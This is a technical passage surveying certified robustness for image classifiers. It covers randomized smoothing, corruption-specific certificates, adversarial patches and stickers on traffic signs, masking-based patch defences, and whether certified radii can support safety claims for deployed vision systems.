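Fog and reduced contrast make images harder for a smoothed classifier because they weaken the image relative to the added noise. Suppose haze cuts a photograph's contrast to a tenth, so that every pixel value lies ten times closer to the average grey. Noise with σ = 0.5 then obscures the photograph as much as noise with σ = 5 would obscure the original. The 2019 ImageNet classifier already gets most photographs wrong at σ = 1, so it would have almost no chance of classifying the hazy one correctly. The program could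 stretch the contrast tenfold before adding the noise, but that would also enlarge any perturbation tenfold, and the certified radius for the incoming image would shrink to a tenth. Experiments with noise training are consistent with this explanation. The CIFAR-10 network that Kireev and colleagues trained only on noisy images scored 71.5% on fog and 58.4% on contrast, lower on both than the network trained with an L2 radius of 0.1.

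Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained networks on random perturbations instead of attacks. The next table gives their error rates for one type of network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. They used 19 corruptions, including four types of noise.

| Training images | Clean error | Error, all corruptions | Error without noise corruptions |
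|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Random L2 perturbations, up to 2.5 | 29.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Mixture of random L0, L2 and L∞ perturbations | 26.0% | 39.3% | 41.8% |

An L0 perturbation sets a limited share of the pixel values to 0 or 1. Training with random L2 perturbations helped against noise, which they resemble, but not against blur, weather or compression. Training with the mixture of perturbations helped against all four. The variety of perturbations used in training seems to matter more than the size of any one kind.

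Siedel and colleagues also measured errors on random perturbations that they judged nearly imperceptible from sample images. They chose an L2 norm of 0.5 for the CIFAR images and 2 for Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64. At the same change per pixel value, these norms become 3.5 and 7 on a 224 × 224 image, both beyond R = 3. The ordinary network's error rose from 23.2% on clean images to an average of 26.1% over six kinds of these perturbations. Training on random L2 perturbations up to a norm of 1 removed this increase but raised the clean error to 24.8%.

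### Certificates in a corruption's own parameters

A certificate can cover a large corruption if it is stated in terms of the corruption's settings instead of pixel changes. Brightness has one setting, the amount β added to every pixel value. To smooth over it, the program classifies many copies of the photograph, each brightened or darkened by one random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Brightening the photograph by β beforehand shifts these random numbers by β. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies with one dimension in place of 150,528, and the label stays the same for any β smaller than τΦ⁻¹(p).

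If τ = 0.2 and the base classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 copies correctly, the certificate covers brightness shifts of up to 0.2 × 2.29 = 0.458, or 117 levels. A 117-level shift has an L2 norm of 178, whereas an L2 certificate with R = 3 covers shifts of just under two levels. The base classifier's task is also easier, because it only has to recognise objects at different brightnesses, not under heavy noise.

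The method, often called transformation-specific smoothing, requires changes whose amounts add, so that brightening by β and then by b equals brightening by β + b. Contrast meets this requirement if the amount is expressed as an exponent, because multiplying contrast by e^k and then by e^j multiplies it by e^(k+j). With a standard deviation of 0.3 for the exponent and the same votes, the certificate covers contrast from half to twice the original.

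Gaussian blur adds up in its variance, but a variance cannot be negative, so a bell curve won't do. The program can draw the variance from an exponential distribution with mean m instead. An extra blur of variance v makes any set of blurs at most e^(v/m) times as likely as before. If a share 1 − p of the original votes was wrong, at most e^(v/m)(1 − p) can be wrong afterwards, and the label holds as long as this stays below one half:

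v < m ln(1/(2(1 − p)))

For m = 4 (in squared pixels) and p = 0.989, the limit is 15.3, which corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 3.9 pixels.

These certificates are exact only if the real change follows the formula. Overexposure clips bright areas of a photograph to white, and subtracting β afterwards does not restore the lost detail. So the brightness certificate does not cover overexposure, although it may indicate how well the classifier performs under it.

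Rotation is difficult for a different reason: turning an image by 5 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 10 degrees once, because the program interpolates between pixels each time. Ordinary L2 certificates with a small radius can still cover a range of rotations, even though the rotations themselves have far larger L2 norms. The program certifies the photograph at many closely spaced angles, each with the same label and a radius R. If every angle in between gives an image less than R from one of these, the label is certified for the whole range. The spacing has to be very fine, since moving the single edge from the earlier example by a tenth of a pixel already has a norm of about 1.6.

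Frost on a lens has no simple parameter that randomized smoothing could vary. One option is to train a network that generates a frosted photograph from a clean one and a short list of numbers, and to certify a radius in the space of those numbers. This learned perturbation set includes any frost the network can produce within the radius. How useful the certificate is for real frost depends on how closely the generated frost resembles it, which a proof about the classifier cannot establish.

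### Measuring direction instead of size

Muthukumar and colleagues try to separate changes that preserve the correct label from changes that alter it, whatever their norm. For a photograph x, they take 50 representative training images from each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Each such image x̃ defines an unsafe direction, the one that leads from x to x̃. A perturbation δ gets a score that depends on how far it moves in the worst of these directions:

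score(x, δ) = max over x̃ of ⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ / (½‖x̃ − x‖²)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The score is zero if δ points away from every x̃. It reaches 1 when δ goes halfway to some image of another class, and 2 when δ goes all the way. The score for the same δ can vary between photographs, and reversing the sign of δ can change the score on a given photograph.

If boundaries are flat, independent noise should give very low scores. Noise with s = 0.38 moves a photograph only about 1.5 along even the worst of 50,000 random directions, which gives a score of about 0.02 at a typical distance of 130. But the lionfish photograph has a score of 0.51 for Gaussian noise. Clipping probably explains much of the difference, because it brightens dark pixels and darkens bright ones, which acts partly like a loss of contrast.

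| Change to the lionfish photograph, highest severity | Score |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.12 |
| Defocus blur | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.51 |
| Brightness | 1.41 |
| Contrast | 1.54 |
| Fog | 1.87 |
| Snow | 2.53 |
| Change to a picture of another class | 3.30 |

A threshold of 1 on the score accepts noise, blur and compression and rejects the change of class. By the estimates above, an L2 limit between 109 and 155 would do the same for this photograph, but with a much smaller margin. The change of class has about 1.4 times the norm of the Gaussian noise but more than six times its score. Muthukumar and colleagues found a similar pattern across 150 corruptions, averaging over 5,000 photographs for each. But the threshold also rejects brightness and weather. They argue that severe weather and digital corruptions tend to remove most of an image's useful content. This is plausible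 for fog and snow but much less so for brightness, the corruption that ResNet-50 handles best.

The opposite mistake may be more serious. Under the formula, a perturbation of norm 30 can score above 1 only if a comparison image is within 60 of the photograph. Gaziv and colleagues found perturbations of norm 30 that moved about 90% of people's answers out of the original category. If every comparison image is farther away than 60, the score would treat all of those perturbations as preserving the label. Evidently, some of the smallest changes that make people see a picture differently do not lie on straight lines to other photographs.

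The score can use extra information about the task, such as a mask that marks the object. With the mask, the score for a change confined to the background of one photograph fell from 1.4 to 0, and the score for a change confined to the object rose from 0.68 to 1.78.

It has no certificate yet. Muthukumar and colleagues ran standard L∞ attacks with a limit of 16/255 on six published robust networks, then shrank the perturbations to meet a limit on the score as well. The strongest network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. They acknowledge that an attack designed for the combined limit would probably find more errors, so these accuracies are likely too high.

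## Physical attacks and certificates for patches

An attacker can try to fool a vision system by putting a sticker on an object instead of editing pixel values. Researchers usually model this as a patch, a small region of the image that the attacker can replace with any content. A patch makes a large change in one place, but an L2 certificate covers mainly faint changes.

### The L2 norm of a patch

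A 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image and contains 3,072 pixel values. If all of them go from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the change is √3,072, or 55.4. A real patch replaces one varied pattern with another, so the typical change is smaller. An RMS change of 0.3 inside the patch gives a norm of 16.6.

| Patch | Share of image | Norm at full contrast | Norm at an RMS change of 0.3 | Even change allowed by R = 3 |
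|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.07% | 10.4 | 3.1 | 74 levels |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 27.7 | 8.3 | 28 levels |
| 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 55.4 | 16.6 | 14 levels |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 110.9 | 33.3 | 7 levels |

A radius of 3 therefore covers a 32 × 32 patch only if the patch is a faint tint that changes pixel values by at most 14 levels. At an RMS change of 0.3, even a 6 × 6 patch is slightly too large for this radius.

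More noise would not close the gap. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying a norm of 16.6 requires a σ of at least 4.4, and certifying 55.4 requires at least 14.5, far above the usual levels of 0.25 to 1. A smoothed classifier may still withstand many patches in practice, but its L2 certificate doesn't prove that it will.

### Stickers and altered signs in front of a camera

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table next to a banana. The image network VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. The patch also had some effect on another developer's recognition app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

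In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested altered stop signs on networks they had built. One network classified 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. They photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and counted an attack as successful when the network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45". They also filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

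The next table includes the main results from these two studies and from a later test on commercial cars.

| Study | Setting | Altered area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Tabletop, one known network | Sticker beside the object | "Banana" becomes "toaster" |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 15 camera positions | Whole face of the stop sign, subtly | 100% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 15 camera positions | Graffiti-like stickers on the sign | 67% |
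| Eykholt and colleagues | 15 camera positions | Black and white stickers on the sign | 100% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Video from a moving car | Black and white stickers on the sign | 84.8% of frames |
| Wang and colleagues | Four commercial cars at 5 mph | Stickers on stop and speed limit signs | 2 of 30 combinations |

The sticker results don't include the stickers' area as a share of the image, so we have to assume one to estimate the norm. Suppose white stickers cover 5% of a 224 × 224 picture of a stop sign and change each red pixel they cover from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The norm is then about 58, or 19 times a radius of 3. A subtle poster could have a much smaller norm, but as Eykholt and colleagues point out, the change still has to be strong enough for the camera to register.

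These attacks succeeded against classifiers that received a picture already cropped to the sign, but a car first has to find the sign in the whole scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the stop-sign stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time, though Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their attack fooled one. *Adversarial camera stickers* proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the sign.

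In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car on the road. A test of one car is weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from large brands. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car at 5 mph towards a sign about 50 metres away on the roof of a parking structure. The stickers came from three published attacks that aim to make a sign go undetected. The researchers had no access to the cars' own networks, so they prepared each attack on two public ones.

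Two of the 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on networks the attacker could not inspect. Both successes were with stop signs on the same car model, but that model's recognition of speed limit signs withstood all six attacks. One of the two successes used the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

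Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, since one with a true success rate of 60% would still fail all three about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

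One possible reason for the low success rate is that some cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still acted as if the sign were there. Suppose such a car has ten chances to read a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of blocking each reading, independently of the others. The car misses the sign only if all ten readings fail, which happens 35% of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once. If it has a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it succeeds 65% of the time.

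When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for this memory, some success rates fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model without it also resisted every attack, and the model that failed twice had it.

### The missing reference image

An L2 certificate covers changes to a particular reference image. When an attacker edits a file, the reference is the original file, but when a camera photographs a sign with a sticker on it, there is no file of the same scene without the sticker.

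A program can still compute a certified radius for the photograph it receives. Suppose this radius is 3. If a photograph taken at the same instant without the sticker would have been less than 3 away, the sticker did not change the label. But nobody can take that photograph to check, and judging by the patch norms above, it would usually be much farther away.

Eykholt and colleagues came as close to a reference as a physical test allows by photographing an unaltered sign and an altered one from the same distance and angle. They counted only the pairs in which the network read the unaltered sign correctly. This shows that the stickers caused the errors. However, two photographs taken at different moments also differ in ways unrelated to the stickers, and these differences alone can exceed R.

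Suppose a 224 × 224 frame shows a plain red sign, 60 pixels high, against a blue sky. The sign's colour is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and the sky's is (0.6, 0.7, 0.9). If the sign moves sideways by one pixel, two pixels change in each of its 60 rows, one at each edge. Each of these 120 pixels changes by an L2 norm of about 1, so the whole frame changes by about 11. A shift of just over a quarter of a pixel is enough to exceed a radius of 3.

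A car moving at 20 mph covers about 30 cm between frames at 30 frames per second. If the sign is 15 metres away and 60 pixels wide, its image widens by about 1.2 pixels from one frame to the next. Each side edge moves by 0.6 pixels, more than twice the shift needed to reach the certified radius.

Even a fixed camera pointed at a still scene has this problem. If random sensor noise has a standard deviation of two levels in each frame, the difference between two frames has a standard deviation of 2.8 levels per pixel value and an L2 norm of about 4.3.

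The smoothed classifier may well label all of these frames correctly, and each frame can have its own certificate. But a certificate for one frame doesn't apply to the next, even when the scene looks the same. A test on one photograph of a sign therefore doesn't prove how the classifier will label that sign as a car approaches it.

### Certificates for patches

Patch certificates assume a limit on where the attacker can change the image, rather than on how large the changes are. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) replace Gaussian noise with masking. Their base classifier receives only a vertical band of the image, s pixels wide. It classifies the band at every horizontal position, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

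A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + s − 1 of these bands. In the worst case, each touched band takes a vote from the leading label and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The winner therefore stays the same if its lead is greater than

2(m + s − 1)

In an image 299 pixels wide, a patch 42 pixels wide touches at most 66 of the 25-pixel bands, so a lead of more than 132 votes is safe. If "hummingbird" gets 210 votes and the runner-up gets 60, no patch of that size can change the result, whatever is printed on it. The program counts every band rather than a random sample, so the guarantee has no error rate. Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against a 42 × 42 patch, which covers 2% of a 299 × 299 image. Accuracy without a patch was only 44.6%, largely because a narrow band often doesn't show enough of the object.

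*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of small blocks, later made this approach more accurate and reduced the computation it needs. Another early method, PatchGuard, uses networks whose internal features each depend on a small part of the image. It certified more images than band smoothing, but *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls its guarantees brittle, because a version set up for one patch size gives no guarantee for slightly larger patches.

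*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does the reverse and hides only a small part of the image at a time, so that an ordinary classifier can still recognise the object. For a 32 × 32 patch and 224 × 224 images, its formula gives 36 overlapping masks of 64 × 64 pixels. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. A test image gets a certificate if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

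Suppose a photograph of a dog passes this test, and an attacker then adds a patch. The program first classifies 36 copies of the altered photograph, each with one mask. At least one mask hides the patch, so at least one copy gets the label "dog". If all 36 labels agree, the answer must be "dog".

If the labels differ, the program tests each minority label in turn. It keeps the mask that produced the label and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. It accepts the label only if all of these copies get that label. A minority label of "cat" always fails, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label back to "dog". A minority label of "dog" passes when the first mask hides the patch. If no minority label passes, "dog" must be the majority label, and the program returns it.

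The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet from the comparison by Xiang and colleagues. The last two rows use the same defence with different base classifiers.

| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band smoothing | 44% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81–82% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
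| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

PatchCleanser lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. It takes about 0.7 seconds per image, while Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an L2 radius.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch, with a single round of masking. They arrange the masks so that each possible patch is covered by exactly six of them. If the masked copies receive different labels, the program returns a label that occurs exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does.

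This rule seems to let an attacker force a wrong label. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give "dog" and the attacker turns all but one of the other votes to "cat". "Dog" then has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and the program returns "cat". The four theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover every patch, but they don't rule out such a vote. PatchCleanser has a second round because an attacker can manipulate the votes from copies where the patch is still visible.

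As the rule is stated, the 75.5% is not a proven accuracy, so it is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues obtained for an older method that guarantees only that a patch will be detected. The single round also may not save computation. Lyu and colleagues' settings for a 2% patch need 1,176 masks by their own formula, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 different predictions.

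### Limits of patch certificates

The defender has to assume a size, shape and number of patches. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for one that covers a quarter of the image. In a test on 500 images, it was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% for any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each. The two-patch result is relevant to road signs because Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on a sign at once. They also used posters that covered the whole sign, and certificates for small patches don't apply to those.

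ImageNet results also don't carry over to every task. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of 2,000 test images, and none of the 651 speed limit signs. A mask over the centre of a sign hides the digits, so a 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign.

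Training the networks on signs with the same masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. When the masks hide most of the digits, the network must rely on what remains, including the sign's surroundings. Those cues might not work on other roads. Saxena and colleagues also tested the defence against actual attacks. Their best network reached 85.7% accuracy, but all the patches were digital and designed to fool the undefended network.

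Certified accuracy also doesn't show whether the prediction for a particular photograph taken in use is robust. The test requires the correct label and an image without a patch, so Xiang and colleagues present the result as an estimate of robustness in deployment, not as a guarantee for individual images.

Masking does allow a weaker claim that needs no reference image. If the patch is no larger than assumed, at least one of the 36 masked copies of a received photograph contains none of the attacker's pixels. So if all 36 copies get the same label, the attacker did not cause that label, although the base classifier may still have made an ordinary mistake. *MRCert* (2026) develops certificates for images that may already contain a patch when the program receives them.

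A defense can also raise an alarm when the predictions on the masked copies differ. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares certificates for such detectors with their measured performance under patch attacks. For several masking methods, the certified share was closer to the measured success rate on ImageNet than on simpler datasets. But an attacker who only wants to disable the system can trigger the alarm every time, which is a serious weakness in a car with no driver to take over.

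Patch certificates also assume that nothing outside the patch changes. But a bright sticker may cause a camera to darken the whole picture slightly, and lens blur and file compression spread the sticker's edges. Allowing a margin around the patch can account for the blurred edges, but not for the change in exposure. To account for both, the certificate would have to cover a small change everywhere as well as a large one in the patch.

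### Edits to a digital file

L2 certificates fit best when the attacker changes a file directly. Levine and Feizi observe that small-distortion threat models implicitly assume the attacker can interfere with the network's input. An attacker can do this by altering a scan in a hospital archive or a photograph before uploading it. The original file is then a real reference image, and the attacker can set each pixel value precisely, without a printer or camera degrading the pattern.

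The radii also cover some actual edits. Even at R = 0.5, the certificate holds if an attacker changes about 16,000 values, or 11% of the image, by one level each.

Suppose someone alters a scan in an archive, and the owner recovers the original from a backup. If the original has a certified radius of 2 and the altered copy is 1.2 away, the edit did not change the smoothed classifier's label, barring the small chance that the stated radius is too large. The certificate applies to the network's inputs, so the owner must measure the distance between the two images after any cropping and resizing.

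The attacker also needs a reason to keep the distortion small. For example, someone who knows the original might see the file, or the picture might lose its value if it visibly changed. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who notice a patch may think it is art. If nobody looks at the file, an attacker can paste in a 32 × 32 patch as easily as change every pixel value by one level.

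## Whether a certified radius supports a safety claim about a system in use

A certified radius applies to one image, so it does not by itself show how often a system will fail in its intended conditions of use. To support a claim about that failure rate, we also need to know how many images have a large enough radius and how large the disturbances are in practice.

### A bound on the error rate

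Suppose a camera, a file format or an attacker changes a clean image before it reaches the classifier. If the clean image has the correct label with a certified radius of at least r, and the change has an L2 norm below r, the classifier also labels the changed image correctly. An error therefore requires either a clean image without such a certificate or a disturbance that is too large. The chance of one or the other is at most the sum of the two chances:

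error rate ≤ (1 − certified accuracy at r) + P(norm of the disturbance ≥ r)

This holds for every r, even if an attacker tailors each disturbance to the image. A larger r shrinks the second term but enlarges the first.

The 2019 classifier at σ = 1.00 has certified accuracies of 38% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2. If 90% of disturbances have norms below 0.5 and the rest have norms between 0.5 and 2, the bound is 62% + 10% = 72% at r = 0.5, and 81% at r = 2. If the size of the disturbance also doesn't depend on the image, we can apply each accuracy to its own share of the disturbances, which lowers the bound to 0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 64%.

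The test images have to resemble the images in use. This assumption fails if an attacker chooses the images, because the attacker can submit only images without a certificate, which raises the first term to 100%.

A certified radius applies to the L2 norm of the change at the classifier's input. If a program first shrinks a photograph by averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 in the original has a standard deviation of 0.01 at the input.

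The program in use also has to run the smoothed classifier, with enough noisy copies of each image to determine the top label. The flat-boundary argument shows that this label's share of the votes on a disturbed image is at least Φ((R − ‖δ‖)/σ). With σ = 0.5, R = 1 and a disturbance of norm 0.5, that is 84%. A program that draws 100 copies needs about 67 votes for one label before it answers, so it would almost always answer. At a norm of 0.95 the guaranteed share is only 54%, and the program could abstain most of the time. If abstentions count as failures, the claim needs a margin between the largest expected disturbance and R.

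### What the bound gives on ImageNet

At r = 0.5, the 49% certified accuracy from 2019 gives an upper bound on the error rate of at least 51%, even if no disturbance is larger than 0.5. The 49% is an estimate from 500 images, and using the lower end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval, about 45%, raises the bound to about 55%. The small chance that an individual radius is too large adds at most 0.1 percentage points.

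Newer classifiers do better. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) builds on the denoising method of Carlini and colleagues. It searches for noise that makes the denoiser's output hardest to classify, then trains the classifier on that output. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) drops the separate denoiser and trains one network to give clean and noisy versions of an image similar representations. The next table gives the bound for these classifiers, assuming that no disturbance reaches r.

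| Source | r | Certified accuracy | Test images | Bound | Bound with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 49% | 500 | 51% | 55% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 12% | 500 | 88% | 90% |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | 0.5 | 64% | 500 | 36% | 40% |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | 2.5 | 25% | 500 | 75% | 78% |
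| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 74% | 100 | 26% | 34% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 3.0 | 29% | 100 | 71% | 78% |

The 74% comes from only 100 images, so allowing for sampling error reduces its lead over the 64% from 10 percentage points to between 5 and 6. None of these bounds would support a safety claim for a system whose errors matter. The bounds also can't fall below a classifier's error rate on clean images, which is 21% for the classifier with 74%.

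A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 would require a correct, certified label on essentially every image. The obstacle is the classifier's accuracy under noise, rather than the certificates' error rate or the computing time. To support the claim with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 test images, all correctly classified and certified. The certificates' usual error rate, α = 0.001, would use up the whole allowed failure rate, so α would have to be far smaller, but reducing it to one in a million only lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computing time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with the 2019 procedure at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 90 for 3,000 images.

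Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.6 levels, has a norm of 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9, on a 224 × 224 image, and this norm hardly varies from frame to frame. The noise therefore exceeds a radius of 3 practically every time, so the second term of the bound becomes 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A better classifier doesn't help, because with 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 1.0 no certified radius can be larger than 3.81. The noise would need a standard deviation under 0.0077 to stay below a radius of 3, and under 0.0013, about a third of a level, to stay below 0.5.

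The bound works much better for small images and easy tasks. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey pixels. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a 2021 method with a certified accuracy of 98.2% on MNIST at radius 0.5. The same sensor noise has a norm of 0.28 on an MNIST image, so the second term is practically zero and the bound is 1.8%, plus sampling error.

### An empty bound is a missing proof

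An empty bound doesn't mean that the system fails. For sensor noise of 0.01, the same votes can support a proof, by a different method, that the system doesn't fail.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.989, a photograph has a certified radius of about 1.15. The sensor noise raises the standard deviation of the total noise from 0.5 to 0.5001. Even in 150,528 dimensions, these two noise distributions overlap so much that no base classifier's vote share can differ between them by more than about 4.4 percentage points. The top label therefore still gets at least 94% of the votes, averaged over all possible noisy frames.

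Cohen and colleagues mention a later result by other researchers that rules out very low vote shares on a few frames within that average. Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of L2 distance, and random noise in many dimensions barely moves a function that changes this slowly. The standard deviation of Φ⁻¹ of the vote share from frame to frame is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and its average is at least 1.5. The label changes only if this value falls to zero, which is at least 75 standard deviations below the average.

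So the label is safe in practically every frame, although the norm of the noise is more than three times the certified radius. The argument assumes independent Gaussian noise without clipping. It still holds at a standard deviation of 0.02 but fails well before 0.08, the mildest noise in ImageNet-C.

Direct testing is simpler for random disturbances, because a tester can add realistic noise to a few thousand images and count the errors. ImageNet's photographs come from real cameras, so accuracy on unaltered images already reflects some sensor noise, and only additional noise counts as a disturbance. Testing with random noise can't sample a determined attacker's choices, so a certificate contributes most when someone chooses the disturbance on purpose and something limits its norm.

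### Certificates computed in use

A system could also certify each image as it arrives. If the attacker's change was smaller than the received image's certified radius, the classifier would give the clean original the same label, though that label may still be wrong.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet give security. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, it has a certified radius of 0.34 for every input but mislabels nearly all of them. They also point out that an attacked image can have its own certificate for the wrong label, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image.

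This is correct, but it doesn't account for how large the tampering must have been. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly with radius 1, and an attacked copy gets a wrong label, also with radius 1. The two certified regions can't overlap, so the attack must have a norm of at least 2. If something else limits the attacker to smaller changes, this outcome is impossible. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker has a known limit, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can know that limit. This is a serious problem on ImageNet, where people overlook many attacks larger than the usual radii.

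If the size of attacks has a known limit, certificates computed while the system is in use tighten the bound on wrong answers. Suppose the system answers only when the received image has a radius of at least r, and every attack is smaller than r. Each answer then matches the label the classifier gives the clean image, so wrong answers can't be more frequent than errors on clean images. At r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this lowers the bound from 26% to 21% for the classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues, and from 54% to 43% for the 2019 classifier.

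The drawback is that the classifier sometimes gives no answer. An attack of norm a can reduce the radius by at most a, so an image with a clean radius of 2r keeps a radius of at least r under any attack smaller than r. At r = 0.5, the 2025 classifier would therefore answer correctly on at least 64% of images, apart from sampling error. It would answer wrongly on at most 21%, and an attacker might be able to prevent an answer on the remaining 15%. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system does when it gets no answer.

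Lin and colleagues argue that robots and autonomous vehicles need certificates computed in real time, during use. The fastest ImageNet classifier in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* takes 6 seconds per image with 10,000 noisy copies, and a camera at 30 frames per second delivers 180 frames in that time. The most accurate classifier takes 101 seconds with 100,000 copies, and some older methods in the paper's comparison take much longer, up to 52 minutes.

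Certifying a small radius takes much less computation. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.933 and the radius is 1.5σ, or 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If five of the copies get other labels, the radius is still about 0.5. At the fastest classifier's speed, labeling 100 copies takes 0.06 seconds, and guessing the top label beforehand takes about as long.

Errors also accumulate in continuous use. At 30 frames per second and α = 0.001, up to 108 radii per hour could be too large on average. Designers can choose a smaller α, but this makes the radius somewhat smaller.

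*RRISE* examines whether a program could certify a new image without running the classifier many times. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to predict the vote counts with a trained network, which was faster but had no formal guarantee. A predicted radius is a certificate only if someone proves a limit on the prediction error.

### Whether attackers need small changes

A safety claim based on a certified radius assumes an attacker who keeps the L2 norm of the change small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. The attackers in their examples face other limits and usually have a simpler option.

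| Attacker's aim | What limits the attacker | Simpler option |
|---|---|---|
| Stream a boxing match illegally | Viewers must still enjoy it | Crop the video or film a screen |
| Make a car miss a stop sign | Very little | Cover the sign or knock it over |
| Avoid traffic camera fines | The plate should look normal to police | Use a spray that overexposes photographs |
| Cash an altered cheque | A bank teller may compare it with the scanned image | Forge it in the traditional way |
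| Send spam as an image | The advertisement must be readable | Design the image from scratch |

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier makes a mistake. Defences that reduce accuracy on clean images make this attack more likely to work. For the 2019 smoothed classifier, it succeeds on 33% of images at σ = 0.25 and on 56% at σ = 1.00, so the settings with the largest certified radii are the most vulnerable to this attack.

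One MNIST classifier had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ limit of 0.3. Changing only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, reduced its accuracy to 0%, although the digits stayed readable. Drawing a randomly placed line across the digit caused an error after a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network.

The argument has a gap, which Gilmer and colleagues partly acknowledge. An attacker may prefer small changes even without strictly needing them, because a less visible attack can remain in use longer and is easier to deny. A certificate could then be useful by forcing the attacker to make more visible changes, but the radii available on ImageNet are too small for that. An attacker who has to exceed an L2 norm of 3 can use 4.7, and most people would still not notice the change.

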